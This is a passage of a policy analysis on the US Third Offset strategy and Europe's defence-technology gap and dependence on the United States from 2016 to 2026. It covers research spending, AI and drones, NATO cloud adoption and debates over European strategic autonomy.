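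The European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2024-2025* (2025) shows that EU countries still spend far less than the United States on defence research, development and testing. In 2024 they spent €13 billion, while the Pentagon spent about €138 billion. That was 4 percent of total European defence spending and 16 percent of the American defence budget. Two EU countries paid for more than 80 percent of Europe's research and technology. Joint projects received a little over €500 million, about a tenth of the total, although the target is a fifth. Money is therefore still scattered or absent in most of Europe, much as Bellais and Fiott described in 2017.

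### Partners or customers

European companies could make up for some of this by taking part in American programmes, but Fiott doubted that they would get the chance. Bellais and Fiott cite his 2016 article for the point that the Third Offset would not necessarily open the American market to European firms. Stanley-Lockman reports that Europeans mostly saw defence trade with the United States as one-way, although they had some access. Agreements with Norway and 17 EU countries lifted certain "Buy American" restrictions, and one Pentagon programme offered up to $2 million to start a joint project, which is very little for weapons development.

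Fiott also saw a problem in Work's suggestion that allies specialise. Some fields would grow quickly, and no government would volunteer for those with high fixed costs and few customers. It was also unclear whether American companies would leave a field to an ally or continue to compete in it. Fiott thought it might be better for Europeans to invest in new technology themselves.

Louth and Moelling feared that the allies would end up mainly as customers. American officials told them in private interviews that allies would have to buy the new systems, even at the expense of their own national programmes. The Pentagon was already promoting arms exports to reduce its own costs. They warned that European governments could eventually become "virtual client states" of the United States. Many of their ideas come from an article subtitled "Hegemony and Dependency in the Twenty-First Century", which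 Louth had written earlier in 2016 with Trevor Taylor, a colleague at the Royal United Services Institute. The two papers make essentially the same argument, so neither independently confirms the other.

This kind of dependence would build up slowly. A government buys an American system so that its forces can operate with American ones, which leaves less money for a European design. The engineers who would have worked on that design find other jobs. When the system needs replacing 20 years later, only the American company has the experience to build its successor. The follow-on principle would then favour a foreign supplier.

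In 2016 this was a plausible risk with little evidence for it. The officials were anonymous, and most of the systems they wanted to sell did not exist yet. Britain had started an innovation programme linked directly to the American one, while Germany was hardly aware of the strategy. Louth and Moelling expected the larger countries, which have most of the arms industry, to try to keep up in selected fields, and the smaller ones to continue buying from the United States. Companies might act differently from their governments by joining American research projects or looking for partners in Asia.

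Buying American could even be better value for a time, if European arms companies are as inefficient as Bellais and Fiott suggest. They want to open a closed industry to newcomers, but they also warn that European firms will face foreign competitors at home unless Europe acts, and their article does not fully resolve this tension. Commercial technology makes the choice harder because so much of it is American. A European drone that runs on American software leaves its owner partly dependent on the United States.

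A European company that joins an American programme is therefore likely to gain only if it has something the Pentagon cannot easily get elsewhere. It can then negotiate for a share of the work and the rights to the results. Research spending gives companies that bargaining power, and Bellais and Fiott mainly proposed that the EU pay for some of the research. The EU had begun in 2015 with €1.4 million for three small projects, one of them on sensors that help autonomous systems avoid collisions. It intended to spend €90 million between 2017 and 2019 and perhaps €3.5 billion between 2021 and 2027, a plan that grew into the European Defence Fund.

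Bellais and Fiott wanted national governments to share the cost of each project, so that EU money would not replace their own. They also wanted the EU to coordinate its members' long-term technology plans and to bring civilian companies and research institutes into projects with arms manufacturers. They admitted that habits in ministries and companies would take time to change and that EU spending would stay far below American levels. Even the full €3.5 billion came to €500 million a year, while the Pentagon had requested $3.6 billion for the Third Offset in 2017.

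## What became of the strategy and of the gap, 2018 to 2026

Work had left it to the next administration, which was Donald Trump's, to choose which Third Offset experiments deserved large-scale funding. Fiott (2018) judged in *America First, Third Offset Second?* that Trump preferred to fund current capabilities rather than technological innovation. In a 2019 book chapter, *Innovating and Offsetting?*, he returned to the political economy of American defence innovation.

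### A strategy without its name

Others thought only the name had gone. According to the German Marshall Fund's *The Future of Transatlantic Strategic Superiority*, the Trump administration avoided the term but kept investing in defence innovation, because the reasons for the strategy still applied. The United States Studies Centre's *Mapping the Third Offset*, written in Australia while James Mattis was US defence secretary, found that the bets on new technology, the search for savings and the institutional reforms were largely continuing.

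Some people and offices also carried over. Work stayed on as deputy secretary for several months under Trump, when he set up the team behind Project Maven. The Pentagon made its Silicon Valley office permanent.

This is compatible with Fiott's view, since a government can continue a programme and still put other things first. The United States Studies Centre says that more ships, a modernised air force, new army equipment, readiness and nuclear weapons competed for the money. New technology also cost more in the short term, because the Pentagon had to develop and produce it before it could save any money.

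Over a longer period, the budget figures support the view that there was continuity. Research and development rose from about 12 percent of the Pentagon's request for 2017 to 16 percent of its budget in 2024, according to the European Defence Agency. These shares include the development of ordinary aircraft and missiles, and the period also covers Joe Biden's presidency. The figures therefore cannot show what Trump preferred in 2018, but they do show that any turn away from research did not last.

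### Whether AI favours the United States

James Hasik, who taught at the US National Defense University, doubted in *Beyond the Third Offset* (2018) that autonomy and AI would give the United States a lasting advantage at all. Stealth aircraft had remained an American strength for decades, but AI might not, because Chinese companies could use the same commercial technology, as Work himself had admitted.

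Hasik also asked which side would gain more if everyone had the technology. An American force fighting far from home depends on ports, cargo ships, large airbases and aircraft carriers. Autonomous weapons that are good at finding concentrated targets would threaten all of these, while China could hide its mobile missiles across a continent. China might then offset the United States. He compared the risk to HMS Dreadnought, the 1906 British battleship that made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's, and gave Germany some hope of catching up.

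Hasik thought the Pentagon had also neglected the organisational half of Work's plan. Work said it drove him "crazy" when people reduced the strategy to AI and autonomy, but Hasik noted that Work's Brussels speech had been almost entirely about those two subjects. If precision weapons became more deadly, forces would have to spread out, and junior officers would need the skill and authority to act alone. Hasik saw little preparation for that. His alternative was a distant blockade of Chinese trade, which needed no new technology.

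The argument depends on AI spreading, and to some extent it has. In *Security of Supply and Interdependency*, Bellais and Fiott (2026) attribute much of the leading work in AI and advanced software to the United States, China, India, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and Singapore. No European country is on their list. The American lead may therefore be less secure than Work hoped, but the gap between America and Europe may be no smaller.

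### Research without products

Europe had looked better placed in 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Fiott and Lindstrom (2018) counted about 62,000 peer-reviewed articles on AI published since 2008. Research centres in the EU's 28 countries had produced 30.7 percent of them, compared with 15.6 percent for China and 15.4 percent for the United States. Britain, which has since left the EU, produced 3,547 of the EU's 19,051 articles. Without Britain, the EU's share falls to 25 percent, which is still the largest.

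Europe was weaker at turning published AI research into patents. The European Patent Register listed just over 200 patents related to AI, many from manufacturers outside the EU, compared with more than 450 for cloud computing and over 10,000 for automobile products. Article counts are a poor measure of quality or military use, as Fiott and Lindstrom acknowledged, and cars are a much older industry. Still, the pattern matches Fiott's earlier view that Europeans were inventive but slow to turn inventions into equipment.

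Fiott and Lindstrom called AI a "strategic enabler", meaning that it improves other equipment and is not itself a weapon. The EU Satellite Centre was already using it to find ships in satellite images and measure their length. They suggested it could also help anti-piracy patrols notice unusual movements at sea, plan safe supply routes and predict when an engine would fail. They expected people to keep control of such systems for quite some time.

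These uses were modest compared with the drone swarms and learning missiles in Work's speeches, partly because the brief was about EU missions, which mostly involve crisis management and training. But few Europeans were thinking about AI in a major war. Franke (2019) found in *Not Smart Enough* that Europeans thought too little about military AI in general. France treated the technology as part of geopolitical competition, while Germany saw it only as an economic and social matter.

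The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development, was supposed to help turn research into equipment. In 2018 the European Commission planned to reserve 5 percent of it for disruptive technologies. Fiott examined innovation trends in the fund's 2021 to 2024 projects in a 2025 brief. Most EU governments, and even the Commission, had been reluctant to favour European suppliers, but the fund's rules now take into account whether a project strengthens production in Europe.

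### Cheap drones and the war in Ukraine

One purpose of the Third Offset was to make defence affordable again. The United States Studies Centre gives the example of a $2 billion American destroyer. Chinese cruise missiles cost $1 million to $3 million each, so a salvo of 32 costs less than $100 million. That salvo could use up all the destroyer's interceptors, which cost another $300 million, and leave the ship defenceless. Cheap drones make the cost ratio even worse for the defender. Hasik warned that without lasers or electric guns, even a defence run by AI would have a limited number of rounds, often more expensive than the weapons they shot down.

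In the war in Ukraine, drones costing a few hundred dollars and built largely from commercial parts have destroyed armoured vehicles worth millions. This supports Work's belief that useful military technology would come from civilian industry, but it weakens the idea that the richest country would benefit most, because Ukraine had neither America's research budget nor a large high-technology arms industry. Small drones are probably the easiest part of the gap for European forces to close, provided governments can buy them before they are out of date.

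Ukraine also used commercial software for military purposes. In *Counting on the Cloud?* (2025), Fiott and Calcara cite DELTA, which gives Ukrainian commanders at every level a live picture of the battlefield. Early in the war, the government moved sensitive data to commercial cloud providers to protect it from Russian attacks on Ukraine's own infrastructure.

None of this replaced older weapons. The war quickly used up European ammunition stocks, and factories could not expand fast enough because they lacked propellant, explosives and shells. Poland bought howitzers and tanks from South Korea. After 2022, European governments therefore had to pay for both artillery and software, and the shortage of shells was more urgent.

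### Thirty-two allies and no common cloud

Cloud computing is a good test of whether the allies can share data, because AI needs large amounts of data and computing power. It also shows what has become of the combat cloud that air force generals were discussing in 2015. Fiott and Calcara surveyed the whole alliance in July 2025 and found no single NATO cloud. Below is a condensed version of their list of what each country had.

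| Situation in July 2025 | Allies |
|---|---|
| Named military cloud in use | Germany (due for completion in 2027), United Kingdom, United States |
| Military cloud in development | Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal, Türkiye |
| Cloud services for particular tasks | Albania, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Greece, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Spain, Sweden |
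| No military cloud and no military use listed | Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Hungary, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia |

The Pentagon buys the American system, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, from several companies, and it serves every branch of the armed forces. The Pentagon set it up after cancelling an earlier project in 2021. The US Army has become more cautious about clouds for troops in combat, because it does not want soldiers to spend their time managing a network. In a Canadian exercise, however, units with a cloud-based network could move more freely and did not have to gather in one place, where an enemy could attack them.

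In Europe, Britain has promised £1 billion for a "Digital Targeting Web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Türkiye wants a fully national system by 2028. France and Spain were planning cloud services partly for the joint European fighter project, which has since failed.

Fiott and Calcara divide the allies into those that want sovereign clouds and those that are more open to commercial providers, but the distinction is not sharp. France regards its military cloud as a matter of national autonomy and has entrusted it to Thales, a French company, but Thales's cloud business uses Google technology. The French government requires any foreign parts of the system to be located in France. This protects the data from some kinds of interference, but France still needs an American company to maintain and update the software.

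The allies made some progress towards common rules in July 2024, when 22 defence ministers agreed to work on a standard cloud model. But the problem of permission that Deptula described in 2015 was still largely unsolved ten years later, because NATO had no fully agreed standards for sharing sensitive data. Governments also have different laws and trust some allies more than others.

Fiott and Calcara recommend a "federated" arrangement, in which each country keeps its own cloud and connects it to the rest, and a larger role for commercial firms. Microsoft, which sells cloud services to governments, supported their study, so there is reason for caution about the recommendation. This is less of a concern for the survey, which readers can check country by country. But the survey is quickly becoming outdated. Hill (2026), in *Nato struggle to keep up with allies' cloud adoption*, reported that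 by July 2026 Romania, which had no military cloud a year earlier, was among the allies adopting cloud services faster than NATO itself.

### From a technology gap to dependence

In 2016 and 2017, Fiott worried that the United States would move ahead and Europeans would be unable to follow. By 2026 the United States was also pulling back from Europe. The second Trump administration had told Europeans to take primary responsibility for their own conventional defence, reduced US forces on the continent and threatened to seize Greenland.

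In an October 2026 article in *Defence*, Fiott (2026) argues that starting the discussion with spending is misleading. European allies together spend well over €400 billion a year. Their problem is military dependence on the United States, mainly for the capabilities that hold a modern joint operation together, the industrial capacity to sustain a long war, and much of the command structure that would direct it.

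Missile warning is an example of the first. *Europe's Defense Dilemma* (Fix and Fiott, 2026) reports that the United States suspended intelligence cooperation with Ukraine in October 2026, including early warning of ballistic missiles. A country can buy more interceptors, but they are much less useful if it learns of an attack too late. Replacing the warning takes satellites, radars and trained analysts, which no government can put in place in a few months.

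Europe's dependence on American arms makers has become a bigger problem because American factories are short of capacity. The war with Iran in 2026 used up many Patriot missiles, and Bellais and Fiott cite an estimate that the United States will need three years or more to replace its stocks of Patriots and Tomahawks. Washington has delayed or cancelled European orders for both. American companies had spare capacity for allies in the 1990s, but now a European government that has paid for a weapon may have to wait while the US armed forces are supplied first.

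Europeans also depend on American components in equipment they build themselves. The Swedish Gripen fighter has an American engine, which has allowed the United States to block its sale to certain countries. American dependence on foreign suppliers is less of a threat. After the United States expelled Türkiye from the F-35 programme in 2019, it found other suppliers for more than 1,000 parts in about three years. Bellais and Fiott think it almost impossible for European companies to remove American components from their own systems in the same way.

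Command has changed the most. European officers are taking over all three of NATO's joint force commands, the headquarters that would run large operations. But an American still holds the alliance's top military post, as one has since 1951, and the United States has extended its control to all three commands for land, air and sea forces. The top post is hard to hand over because it links NATO to the American nuclear arsenal.

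Fiott also argues that Europe depends on the United States intellectually, and that the habit of leaving strategy to Washington has made Europeans lazy and cautious. This dependence is harder to measure than missile stocks, but it fits the muted European reaction to the Third Offset ten years earlier. He sees grounds for optimism in rising investment and production, but other assessments are more guarded. Ruitenberg reported in *The good, the bad and the ugly* (February 2026) that Europe was replacing some American capabilities faster than others, and that defending itself against Russia without American help would remain difficult for the foreseeable future. The Clingendael Institute's *Catching up* (2026) describes a "double bind", in which Europe needs the United States for advanced technology and China for raw materials.

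Bellais and Fiott do not expect Europe to become self-sufficient, since even the United States buys parts from China. They distinguish between dependence forced on a country and dependence it chooses, preferably with partners of similar strength who need it just as much. Their best example is the Storm Shadow cruise missile, known in France as Scalp. Neither Britain nor France could design such a missile alone, and by sharing the work they avoided buying an American one. Bellais has an interest in the example, as chief defence economist at MBDA, which makes the missile, but the two countries did gain an industry that neither had before.

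Bellais and Fiott call their proposal "strategic indispensability". Europe should make components that others cannot easily replace, such as missile engines or advanced sensors, and build them into its partners' weapons, so that partners would lose something by cutting Europe off. Ideally, partners would need Europe more than Europe needed them, at least in some fields. Bellais and Fiott concede that Europe cannot achieve this with the United States in every field, so the idea is more promising for particular weapons and for partners closer to Europe's size. It also requires European countries to depend on one another, which many of them still resist.

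### Junior partner or equal

*A Transatlantic Defense Industrial Base?* (Caverley, Kapstein and colleagues, 2025), published by the French institute Ifri, presents a debate over whether Europe should even try to become less dependent on the United States. The American scholars Jonathan Caverley and Ethan Kapstein call the hope of strategic autonomy "delusional". They advise Europe to accept the role of junior partner and benefit from American technology.

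They argue that Europeans disagree about the threat itself as well as about which country gets the factories. In a survey of 14 countries, support for sending Ukraine more weapons fell with distance from Kyiv. It was half as high in France as in Poland, and a sixth as high in Italy. Countries near Russia want weapons immediately and buy them wherever they are available, which leaves less money for European production. Spending on both weapons and factories leaves less for research, so the technology gap grows.

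Caverley and Kapstein cite a widely used figure that 78 percent of EU arms imports between mid-2022 and mid-2023 came from outside the Union, most of them from the United States. They also cite a count by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that includes what European countries buy at home and from each other. In that count, American suppliers received 34 percent of orders from February 2022 to September 2024, other outside suppliers 14 percent, and European companies about half. Europe's arms industry is therefore in a stronger position than the first figure suggests.

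Two French researchers, Léo Péria-Peigné and Élie Tenenbaum, make the case for that industry. They point to technology in which European companies do well and question whether the United States is a reliable supplier, given its production delays, limits on how buyers can use its weapons, and strict export controls. They want Europe to keep cooperating with the United States but rely more on its own companies.

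Events since March 2025 have supported the French side's argument about reliability. A junior partner depends on the senior one to deliver, and the delayed missiles and Ukraine's loss of American intelligence show that the United States may not. Caverley and Kapstein expected a less confident Europe to buy more American weapons, but it can do so only if American manufacturers have weapons to sell. South Korea has already taken some of those orders.

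They have a stronger case on European disunity, which an American withdrawal does not fix. The Clingendael Institute found in April 2026 that buying finished weapons nationally was still the lowest-risk choice for European governments. That choice is reasonable for a ministry that needs air defence next year, even if European companies lose orders.
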